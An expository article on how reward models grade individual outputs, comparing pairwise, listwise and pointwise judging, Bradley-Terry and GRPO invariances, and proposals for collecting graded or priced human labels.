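# Training reward models to grade individual outputs, and why it is hard

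## What it means to grade a single output

A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, higher for better outputs. The output can be a chat reply, a proof, a summary or a piece of code, and the reward model is nearly always a language model adapted for scoring. Reward models became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned text predictors into assistants. People compare outputs, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores then replace human judgments during training, which produces far more outputs than people could read. The difficulty is that most reward models learn from comparisons ("A is better than B") but have to supply grades ("A is a 7"), which often come out coarse and inconsistent.

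The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages at which developers use the scores. In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. In best-of-N selection, a finished model generates N outputs for one prompt and the system keeps the highest-scoring one, without further training. In filtering, developers score a large pool of generated outputs and keep the better ones as training data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Manning edition) describes a common form of filtering called rejection sampling, in which the original model trains further on only its top-scoring outputs.

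*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that evaluation metrics, like reward models, score how good a generated text is. However, developers use metrics to monitor a model rather than to train it. In both fields, "judge" means any language model that evaluates outputs, whether or not it was trained to do so.

### Alone, in pairs or in lists

A pointwise judge receives one output and scores it. A pairwise judge receives two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, and a listwise judge receives a set of outputs and ranks or scores them. Only a pointwise judge can give an absolute score, which rates one output on its own and should mean the same thing whatever other outputs exist.

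*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of each format for reward models in RLHF. Turning pairwise verdicts into a score for every output often requires comparing all the pairs, so 16 outputs take 120 comparisons, whereas a pointwise judge would need only 16 grades. Listwise scores can shift when the set changes, so an output that gets a 7 in a weak set might not get a 7 in a strong one. Pointwise scores avoid both problems, but models that write out their judgments have usually needed human ratings of individual outputs to learn pointwise scoring, and these ratings cost more to collect than preferences.

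Reward models also differ in how they produce the score. In a scalar reward model, developers replace the layer that would predict the next word with a small layer that outputs a single value, usually computed from the model's internal state at the last token. A generative reward model writes an assessment and then states a score or verdict, which a program extracts. Generative models take longer than scalar models, but they give reasons for their scores, which scalar models don't. Because generative models sample their text, the same output may get a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. Some designs combine the two by having the model write a critique before a scalar layer produces the score.

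### What the training data fix

Most scalar reward models learn through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each output a hidden score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If outputs A and B have scores a and b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For a single comparison the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

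loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. The model is trained on pairs of outputs but scores them one at a time afterward.

The comparisons are nearly always between outputs for the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, is typical. Labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into every possible pair, which gives six pairs for four outputs and thirty-six for nine. Labelers didn't have to compare outputs for different prompts, such as a proof and a birthday greeting.

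Suppose there are two prompts, one asking for a proof and one for a greeting, with one comparison for each. The table shows a model's scores for the preferred and rejected outputs, before and after adding 10 to both proof scores and subtracting 3 from both greeting scores.

| Prompt | Scores before | Loss | Scores after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 2.0 and 0.5 | 0.20 | 12.0 and 10.5 | 0.20 |
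| Greeting | 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.37 | −2.0 and −2.8 | 0.37 |

The leads are still 1.5 and 0.8, so the loss is unchanged. But the better greeting, which outscored the weaker proof before the shift, now scores 12.5 points below it. Adding more comparisons of the same kind would never give a reason to prefer one set of scores over the other.

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score fits the data equally well. The simple form of this problem is well known in statistics. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes the constant by requiring all the scores to sum to zero, which is enough when comparisons link every item to every other. But reward-model data usually compare responses only with other responses to the same prompt, so they form thousands of unconnected groups. Each group has its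 own free constant, and fixing one leaves the rest free. Asking people for full rankings doesn't help either, because the usual formula for rankings, the Plackett-Luce model, also depends only on score differences within the set.

The InstructGPT team set a zero point by adding a constant to the reward model's scores so that outputs written by labelers averaged zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar correction, subtracting a running mean from the scores. Both corrections shift the scores for all prompts together, so the offsets between prompts remain.

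When a scalar model is trained only on same-prompt comparisons, the data doesn't fix the level of its scores for each prompt, but in practice the levels are probably not arbitrary. A single network scores every prompt, so a feature that wins comparisons within prompts, such as code that runs, will tend to raise scores across prompts too. Some of the resulting level may be sensible. But it depends on the network's starting weights and how the network generalizes, and if the level is wrong for a single output, the comparisons can't correct it.

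A regression reward model learns from ratings instead. Its loss is the squared error, averaged over the rated outputs:

loss = (predicted score − human rating)²

If people rate two outputs 4 and 2 and a model predicts 3.5 and 2.5, the average squared error is 0.25. Adding one point to both predictions raises that error to 1.25 but leaves the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair at 0.31. Ratings therefore determine the level of the scores, provided that raters mean the same thing by a 4 from one prompt to the next. Right-or-wrong labels have a similar effect in mathematics and code, where a model can use labels on single answers to learn the probability that an answer is correct.

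### From score to training signal

In reinforcement learning the policy often never receives the raw score. Group-relative training (GRPO, for group relative policy optimization) has the policy write a group of outputs for one prompt and converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the other outputs for the same prompt. For example, scores of 7, 5, 4 and 4 give advantages of about 1.41, 0, −0.71 and −0.71 (with the sample standard deviation). Adding 100 to all four scores, or doubling them, doesn't change the advantages.

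GRPO subtracts the constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined. This largely explains why reward models have been so useful even though the absolute level of their scores is meaningless. Other policy-gradient methods are similar, because subtracting any baseline that does not depend on the output leaves the expected update the same and only reduces its noise. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) also relies on this standard result.

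The division also makes a small lead in score count as much as a large one. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, works out what happens when all the scores in a group are equal except one that is slightly higher. In a group of eight, the leader gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, whether the lead is a full point or a tenth of one. If differences as small as a tenth of a point are mostly noise, the policy still gets an update of normal size, in a direction determined by chance.

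Ties cause the opposite problem. When every output in a group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Bay and Yearick calculate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight when outputs are marked right or wrong on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with known solve rates. A reward model that gives every decent answer an 8 would also produce ties. Finer scores would break them, but would help only to the extent that the extra digits reflect real differences in quality.

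### Three things a fine grade could mean

Someone who asks for finer grades may want within-prompt discrimination, the ability to tell better outputs from worse ones for the same prompt, even when they are close in quality. They may want one scale across prompts, so that a 7 for a proof and a 7 for a greeting mean equally good work. Or they may want calibration, where an output graded 4 out of 5 fits the scale's description of a 4.

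A grader can have some of the three properties, discrimination, a common scale and calibration, without the others. A teacher who ranks the essays in each class perfectly but marks one class more harshly than another discriminates well but has no common scale. If the same teacher instead marked every essay one point too high, the scale would be common but the calibration would be off. A judge that gives 4 to every competent answer may be right on average but doesn't help in choosing among them.

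*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares how well a judge agrees with reference scores across all answers and among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, on a scale of 0 to 100. Landesberg then split each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 within prompts. Picking the answer the judge scored highest captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick. Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The reference scores came with the dataset,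 and any noise in them would lower the within-prompt correlation, so 0.27 may understate the judge's accuracy. The gap is still a good reason not to trust a single overall correlation.

Best-of-N selection only requires a judge to tell better responses to the same prompt from worse ones. In Landesberg's illustration, four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives them all the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74, even if the judge's scores are well calibrated on average. A judge that ranks the candidates correctly selects the one with quality 0.90, however far its scores are from the true values.

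Group-relative training has the same requirement, but normalization complicates it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives every prompt whose scores vary the same total weight. Some variants of GRPO skip the division, so a two-point gap on one prompt counts twice as much as a one-point gap on another, and the size of a gap has to mean the same thing across prompts. Bradley-Terry gaps have a common unit, but they measure how reliably people prefer one output to another, which is not quite how much better it is. For example, almost everyone will prefer a letter without a typo to the same letter with one, even though the difference in quality is small.

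The scores a filter needs depend on its rule. Keeping the best output for each prompt requires only that the scores rank outputs correctly within each prompt. Keeping the top tenth of a mixed pool requires one scale across prompts. If each prompt's scores were shifted by an arbitrary offset, the filter would partly select for prompts instead of good outputs. Keeping every output that is good enough also requires a stated standard. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticizes Bradley-Terry scores because they reflect only relative preference, which makes it hard to set a reliable acceptance threshold.

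*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the same point about safety gates and routing queries between models, and proposes adding a calibration layer that converts scores into probabilities. This is a reasonable fix if the scores already share a scale. But a layer that receives only the score cannot correct offsets that vary by prompt, because a strong answer to a low-scoring prompt can get the same score as a weak answer to a high-scoring one.

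### Four views

Researchers disagree about what to do. Some would avoid grades where they can and have the judge compare outputs directly, since selection and most training need only an order. Others would ask people for the information that an order leaves out. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for this on the grounds that orderings alone cannot settle which policy is best when each of two policies wins on a different prompt. Two sets of preferences can agree on the better output for every prompt and still weigh the prompts differently. Song and colleagues would keep the easily collected comparisons and derive grades from them, by training a generative model on pairs until it can score single outputs. A fourth group distrusts a single overall score and would replace it with a rubric, a list of separate criteria that a judge can check one by one.

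## The case for comparing outputs and not grading them

Researchers who prefer comparisons argue that people can tell which of two things is better more consistently than they can score either one. A teacher may give an essay 6 out of 10 today and 7 next week, yet rank it above the same second essay both times. These researchers make the same claim about language models acting as judges. They conclude that a system should ask only which output is better and compute any scores it needs from the answers.

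### From Thurstone to Christiano

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to get numbers from choices in "A Law of Comparative Judgment" (1927). Thurstone assumed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, and that the impressions scatter around an average in a bell curve. When someone compares A with B, the object that makes the stronger impression at that moment wins. If a and b are the average impressions, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions, then

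P(A judged above B) = Φ((a − b) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An object that wins 84% of the time therefore lies one s above its rival. Thurstone used the method for qualities that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of crimes. The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one.

Comparisons are steadier than grades when the same error affects both impressions. A teacher in a strict mood marks both essays down by about the same amount, so the choice between them stays the same. The formula doesn't explain this advantage, because if the two impressions vary independently, their difference varies more than either one alone.

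In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on human comparisons. People watched two clips of an agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The researchers then trained a reward model on these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. People would struggle to grade one second of a half-finished backflip, but they can fairly easily see which of two attempts is closer.

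Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because they found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores". They observed this while running the project, and other researchers have since measured human consistency directly. They also tested whether comparisons help the reward model learn, by training one version on exact scores from the simulator. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, while neither format was consistently better on Atari games. Human inconsistency can't explain the robotics result, because the simulator's scores contained no errors. They thought comparisons probably did better there because the rewards varied so much in scale that exact values were hard to predict.

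The reward model of 2017 still gave each clip its own score. Many recent systems go further and have a judge compare the policy's outputs throughout training. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* that scoring responses separately discards the relative structure of subjective judgments. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that the problem grows as training succeeds, because the policy's outputs become more alike and a judge that grades them one at a time puts them all in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9. In its example, scores varied about as much when the same output was graded repeatedly as they did between different outputs. *MindFlow* (2026) makes the same case for judging research ideas. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from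 image editing, where two edits can both follow the instruction and get similarly high scores even though one clearly fits the scene better.

### Why group-relative training needs no absolute level

The formal argument for comparisons is that GRPO ignores the level of the scores, as in the earlier example where adding 100 to all of them changed nothing. To prove this for any group, write sᵢ for the score of output i, m for the group's mean and d for its standard deviation. The advantage is then

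Aᵢ = (sᵢ − m) / d

Now replace every score sᵢ with k·sᵢ + c, where k is any positive number and c is any number. The mean becomes k·m + c. Each score's distance from the mean becomes k·(sᵢ − m), because c cancels, and the standard deviation becomes k·d. The new advantage is

k·(sᵢ − m) / (k·d) = (sᵢ − m) / d = Aᵢ

The policy gets the same update. Since k and c can differ for every prompt, a judge that can't tell whether a group deserves 3s or 9s can do as well as a perfect grader if it gets the relative sizes of the gaps between scores right.

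However, the proof covers only adding and multiplying, so it does not show that the order of the scores alone is enough. Scores of 7, 5, 4 and 4 give the second output an advantage of exactly zero. If the top score rises to 10, the order is the same, but the second output's advantage falls to −0.26 and training now discourages it. A system that collects only verdicts about which output is better therefore needs a method for setting the spacing between scores, and different methods set it differently.

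The result also applies only to the total reward. Cao and colleagues add a bonus for outputs that differ in meaning from the rest of the group, so doubling only the comparison rewards would halve the bonus's relative weight.

Because of this invariance, training can do without the absolute level of the scores, which comparisons don't supply. But this alone doesn't favor comparisons over grades, since GRPO is also unaffected when a pointwise judge scores every output in a group one point too low. Whether comparisons measure the gaps between outputs better than grades do is an empirical question.

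### Turning comparisons into rewards

Suppose the policy has written N outputs for one prompt. The most thorough method compares every pair and rewards each output with its win rate:

reward = wins / (N − 1)

This takes 28 comparisons for eight outputs and 4,950 for 100. Judges often favor an output because of its position in the prompt, so careful developers have them judge every pair in both orders, which doubles the counts to 56 and 9,900. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) used win ratios of this kind to rank generated texts. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) converts the results into Elo ratings, the chess system in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA language model, describes comparing all pairs, despite the number of comparisons, to get a high-quality training signal.

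An earlier NVIDIA report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), describes a scheme that needs fewer comparisons. It arranges the outputs in a circle and compares each one only with the next, so N outputs take N comparisons. The judge grades both outputs in a pair from 1 to 5 and states, on a six-point scale, which is better. An output's reward is the average of its grades from its two comparisons. If both outputs in a pair get a 4, the six-point rating breaks the tie, and a slight preference for one changes the scores to 4.5 and 3.5. The scheme still relies on grades, but the judge assigns them while comparing two outputs.

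When outputs face different opponents, their raw win rates depend partly on how strong those opponents happen to be. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) addresses this by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results, which accounts for each opponent's strength. Each new output is compared with three that have already finished, so a group of 100 needs at most 300 comparisons. Judging can also begin before the slowest output is complete.

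A knockout tournament pairs the outputs at random, drops the losers and repeats until one is left. Each comparison eliminates one output, so N outputs need N − 1 comparisons, which is seven for eight outputs and 99 for 100. The rounds have to run one after another, and there are three for eight outputs and seven for 100. A knockout works well for best-of-N selection, where only the winner matters, but it gives poor rewards for the other outputs. In a random draw of eight, the second-best output has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and finishing in the bottom half.

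Comparing every output with one reference output also takes N − 1 comparisons if the reference comes from the group. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) picks the reference at random and gives each output +1 if it wins and −1 if it doesn't. All the winners get the same reward, however much they differ. An unusually strong or weak reference makes nearly all the rewards identical, so *Writing-Zero* skips prompts with very lopsided results (in a group of 16, a split of 13 to 3 or worse). *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) runs a similar comparison in both orders, which takes 14 calls for eight outputs and 198 for 100.

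Zhang and colleagues combine a reference output with a knockout tournament. The policy generates the reference with random sampling turned off. Comparing the other outputs with it gives a provisional ranking, and the bracket then pairs the top seed with the bottom seed so that the best outputs don't meet early. Outputs that lose in the same round are ranked by their average scores. Song and colleagues object that nobody had measured how much such shortcuts weaken the reward. Zhang and colleagues' results partly answer this. On travel planning, policies trained with the seeded knockout had a win rate of 32.5% against baseline answers, compared with 32.9% when all pairs were compared and 27.8% when outputs were compared only with the reference.

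Listwise ranking puts all the outputs into a single model call. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng et al., 2025) trained a model that takes a prompt, a set of outputs and a principle in plain language, such as a rule that correctness comes before length. The model writes out its reasoning, scores each output from 1 to 5 and ranks them from best to worst. The ranking also orders outputs with the same score, which is necessary when there are, for example, eight outputs and only five possible scores.

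During training, the model received more reward the closer its scores and ranking were to a consensus of four other language models. The penalty for swapping two outputs grew with the gap between their consensus scores, so swapping a 5 and a 2 was penalized more than swapping a 2 and a 1. On Yu and colleagues' own benchmark, the model ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 73.2% for a version trained on the same data split into pairs.

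| Method | Calls for 8 outputs | Calls for 100 outputs | What the reward reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 4,950 | Share of the group beaten |
| Circle | 8 | 100 | Average grade beside two neighbors |
| Knockout | 7 | 99 | Round reached |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 198 | Round reached, then average score |
| One reference from the group | 7 | 99 | Result against the reference |
| Listwise | 1 | 1 | Score or place in the list |

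*Calls with each pair judged once. Judging in both orders doubles the figures for all pairs, both knockouts and the single reference.*

Grading each output alone would take eight calls for eight outputs or 100 calls for 100, so several of these methods need about as many calls as grading. The single listwise call saves less computation than it seems to, because its length grows with the number of outputs. Yu and colleagues trained their model on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while a hundred outputs of 500 tokens each would come to 50,000.

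### What a ranking within the group leaves out

Like a listwise score, an output's win rate depends on the outputs it is compared with. Within one GRPO group this hardly matters. But without ties, the average win rate over all pairs is always one half, so it stays flat throughout training even if the policy improves enormously. Developers therefore need a separate measure of progress. A method that only ranks a group also can't determine whether a single output is good enough to show to a user.

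Preferences can also be circular. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In an all-pairs comparison, each output wins once and the three tie. In a knockout, the output that skips the first round always wins. With a single reference, A gets +1 if the reference is B and −1 if it is C. Yu and colleagues note that Elo scores are also often unstable when preferences are circular. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model doesn't remove the problem, since it uses one hidden score per output to explain every choice. *Reward Reasoning Model* includes the option of repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict. This removes cycles caused by random errors, but not cycles caused by the judge weighing different qualities in different pairs.

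The most serious cost concerns groups in which every output is bad. Zhang and colleagues turn ranks into evenly spaced rewards, with rank 0 for the best output:

reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

In a group of eight, the rewards always run from 1 to 0 and the advantages from about 1.43 to −1.43. If all eight travel plans would make the traveler miss the flight, training still reinforces the best of them as strongly as it would the best of eight excellent plans. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) similarly keeps the range constant by rescaling Elo ratings to run from −1 to 1 within each group.

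Reinforcing the least bad output is often reasonable, because that is how a weak policy improves. It does harm when that output has a fault that training should never encourage, such as invented sources in fluent prose. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has much the same effect on grades. But with grades, unlike ranks, there is no update if all eight plans get a 1, and a developer can choose to skip groups that score badly.

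Forced ranking also weakens Zhang and colleagues' case against grades. They object that GRPO turns small random differences between grades into large advantages. But if eight outputs are equally good and the judge's verdicts are nearly random, the ranks are nearly random too, and they still run from first to eighth. Cao and colleagues partly fix this by splitting the group into random pairs, judging each pair in both orders and discarding the pair if the verdict changes. If they discard every pair, the prompt produces no update.

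### Fixed references

A common reply to these objections is to compare every output with the same outside response. In training a chat model for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA stopped comparing the policy's responses in a circle and compared them all with a fixed response from another model, Gemma 4 31B. The outputs are then never compared with one another, so the other outputs in the group don't affect an output's result, and the comparisons can't form a circle. The share of wins can also rise as the policy improves. But if the reward is only a win or a loss, eight outputs that all lose get the same reward and produce no update.

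Comparing an output with a fixed reference is close to grading it, because the result doesn't depend on what other outputs the policy writes. But the result has a fixed meaning only for that prompt. Beating a reference proof means the same thing as beating a reference greeting only if the two references are equally good.

Jia and colleagues decided against using a strong output from an earlier round as the reference, because an improving policy soon surpasses it. Once nearly every output wins, the comparison does little to identify the best ones. Developers can then switch to a stronger reference, but wins before and after the switch don't mean the same thing.

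## The case for collecting grades directly

A comparison records that one output is better than another but not how much better. Researchers who favor grades argue that a reward model can't reliably learn the size of a difference from labels that don't include it, so they want people to supply labels that do. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz et al., 2025) gives the example of choosing between an action that usually works well but occasionally ends in catastrophe and one that always gives a mediocre result. Two people can rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the one who only slightly prefers the good outcome to the mediocre one should play safe, while the one who strongly prefers it might accept the risk.

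### Two developers with identical data

The formal argument for grades is a theorem in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, by Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum of MIT. They illustrate it with two models and three prompts. On one prompt, model A gives sound medical advice and model B makes a dangerous error. On the other two, B's style is better. If correcting the medical error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is better overall by 99.6, but B wins two of the three comparisons.

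Suppose a second developer is building a tool for fiction writers and values the medical correction at only 0.1. This developer should choose B, which is better by 0.3. The two developers agree on the better answer to every prompt, so they would collect the same comparisons. A training method that uses only those comparisons has to give both developers the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

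More comparisons don't help, because the two developers' datasets stay identical at any size. The theorem is that no method using only same-prompt comparisons can find the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models. It applies to standard RLHF and to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

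In practice, training improves results on some prompts at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell. The data did not indicate which examples mattered most.

Score gaps inferred with the Bradley-Terry model don't reliably show how much better one output is than another, since even a typo can produce a near-unanimous vote. Most preference datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of outputs, so they don't show how often people would prefer each one.

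### Pricing an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking for willingness to pay, a standard measure in economics. A labeler picks the better of two responses and states the most they would spend to get it instead of the worse one. If that amount is w, the reward model's loss is

loss = (score of better response − score of worse response − w)²

For example, if w is 5 and the model scores the responses 4 and 1, the gap is 3 and the loss is 4. Training widens the gap if it is below 5 and narrows it if it is above 5. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, always falls as the gap widens.

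They chose money because ratios between dollar amounts are meaningful. A $5 improvement is worth five $1 improvements, whereas an answer rated 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1. They prove that with enough of these labels to cover every prompt and every pair of responses, maximizing the average learned score always selects the model the developer prefers.

Willingness to pay measures how much better one output is than another, but not how good either is, so each prompt still has a free constant. The theoretical result doesn't depend on that constant, which adds the same amount to every model's total. A developer could therefore learn that repairing a proof is worth ten times as much as polishing a greeting, without learning whether the repaired proof is any good.

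Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, priced improvements for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. They reported that pricing made each item take about 6 to 10% longer. One labeler valued replacing the text "#NAME?" with a real answer about data structures at 6.34, while the gap between two adequate explanations of "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13. Nobody paid these amounts, and some labels give the value relative to a reference improvement instead of in money. To make labelers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. Only one person labeled each training item, and on a small shared set the labelers agreed about 67% of the time.

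A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 55.92% lower squared error than a model trained on comparisons. The amounts probably contain extra information, but this figure overstates how much. Training on squared error pushes a model toward moderate predictions, which lowers the error even when the labels are mostly noise. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that Bradley-Terry must be wrong because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. That argument is weak because Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic distribution for the error in a single comparison, not for the gaps across thousands of pairs.

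### Does training on amounts help?

Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments comparing DPO with a variant, CDPO, which fits the magnitude of each preference. Both methods train the policy directly, so the experiments test whether magnitudes help fine-tuning, but not whether they improve a reward model's grades.

In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Each method then chose a mixture of the two. CDPO favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3% (a tie counts as right for both). The researchers had piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results, so the true advantage may be smaller.

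Another experiment replaced the labelers with a reward model. CDPO used the exact difference between two scores, while DPO used only which one was higher. CDPO's policy earned about 50% more reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO's did after 14,000. Because the magnitudes contained no errors, these results are an upper bound on what human labels could achieve in the same setup.

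The last experiment used the human amounts in ordinary chatbot training:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with labelers | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Agreement, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Agreement, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Agreement where the difference was one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreement where the difference was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
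| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO agreed with labelers less on style and somewhat more on substance, which is the kind of trade-off the medical example calls for. But both methods agreed with labelers only slightly more often than chance. The Arena-Hard result is a 55% increase in wins from a very low base, and the table has no error bars.

### Grading the difference in words

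Labelers can also say how much better one output is, using labels such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2025) points out that a plain choice between two outputs loses these distinctions and discards ties. Several public datasets contain such labels, and developers have used them by adjusting the Bradley-Terry loss. Meta's Llama 2 team tried requiring the preferred output's score to lead by up to three more points when the preference was strong. The HelpSteer2 team multiplied the loss by one, two or three, depending on the strength of the preference.

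Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers pick these numbers by hand, without any model of how people choose a label. They use ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories. The model scores both outputs and takes the difference s. Thresholds divide the possible differences into bands, one for each label, and training learns the thresholds along with the scores. If a label's band runs from l to u, then

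P(label) = σ(u − s) − σ(l − s)

loss = −log P(label that the person chose)

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Suppose "slightly better" covers differences from 0.5 to 2, and "significantly better" covers those above 3.5. A lead of 1.25 then has a loss of 1.03 if the labeler chose "slightly better" and 2.35 if the labeler chose "significantly better". Widening the lead to 5 would raise the loss for "slightly better" to 3.31, while the Bradley-Terry loss would fall from 0.25 to 0.01. When a model can fit every label, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up the scores and thresholds together, so the method adds a penalty on large thresholds.

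On HelpSteer2's test set, which has seven labels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", the ordinal regression model predicted the exact label for 29.7% of pairs and came within one level for 72.5%. The best results from adjusted Bradley-Terry models, with thresholds fitted afterward, were 16.1% and 48.7%. On validation data from the newer HelpSteer3, ordinal regression reached about 55% and 85%. It therefore learns something about how much better one response is than another, though far from perfectly.

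The gains in ranking outputs are less consistent. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Their best version had the highest average in seven of the twelve combinations, and a hand-adjusted loss did in four of the other five. All runs used a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

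They also report that when the model ranked two outputs wrongly, it scored the worse one higher by an average of 0.50 points, 87% less than with plain Bradley-Terry training. Part of that reduction may be a change of units, because the two models' points are not the same size and the penalty on thresholds also keeps the scores small. In another of their tests, moving every training label by one level left the RewardBench average nearly unchanged, which suggests that the benchmark measures little besides the order of outputs.

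Kaufmann and colleagues found only a small benefit from asking people how strongly they prefer one output to another. Their method ranks comparisons by how strong the preference seems and trains the model to reproduce that ranking. In their dataset, four people judged each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear. Training on these marks raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant over 30 runs. Training on the level of agreement among the four people raised it by 3.0 points. Measuring agreement requires several people to judge the same pair, so this result favors asking more people over asking each person for a finer label.

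### Close calls and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives a different reason why comparisons may fail to reveal magnitude. People may split evenly between two outputs because they are equally good, or because they differ in a way that few people notice, such as a fabricated source in fluent prose. Xing writes the log odds of a choice, log(P / (1 − P)), as

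log odds = default + attention × difference in true reward

The default covers habits such as picking the first output or the more familiar format. A 60% preference has log odds of about 0.4. With a default of zero, this could come from a true reward difference of 0.4 and attention of 1, or a difference of 4 and attention of 0.1. It could also come from no difference and a default of 0.4. More votes would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't help choose between these explanations. Xing proves that if the defaults can vary from pair to pair, any set of rewards can fit any choice probabilities.

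Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, outputs A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because the difference between those two is easy to see. Each majority prefers the better output, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons gives B about 1.11, A about 0.98 and C zero, and so ranks B above A.

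This depends on attention varying between pairs, since constant attention with no defaults only rescales the rewards. Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models. If one score per model explains the votes, the log odds should sum to zero around any loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. In these votes, 4.2% of the pattern broke this rule, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). But pooling different voters and prompts could produce the same result, and counting ties as half a win weakened it to p = 0.06.

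Xing's argument is a reason to distrust magnitudes inferred from comparisons, but it doesn't show that grades would do better. A labeler who overlooks a fabricated source will probably also put too low a price on removing it. Xing instead suggests helping people notice what matters and recording how they judge. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) favors decision time, which takes essentially no extra effort to collect and tends to be shorter when a preference is strong. In a visual task that Xing reanalyzed, people took 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. But Kaufmann and colleagues found that decision time worked poorly on written responses, possibly because labelers were also filling in other fields.

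### What the theorem assumes

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem only matters when no available model can give the best answer to every prompt, because comparisons are enough to identify such a model if it exists. This is usually the case for policies that have limited capacity or that training keeps close to their starting point. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that no method using only comparisons can always find the preferred model, but comparisons alone still led to it in 83% of the three-prompt trials.

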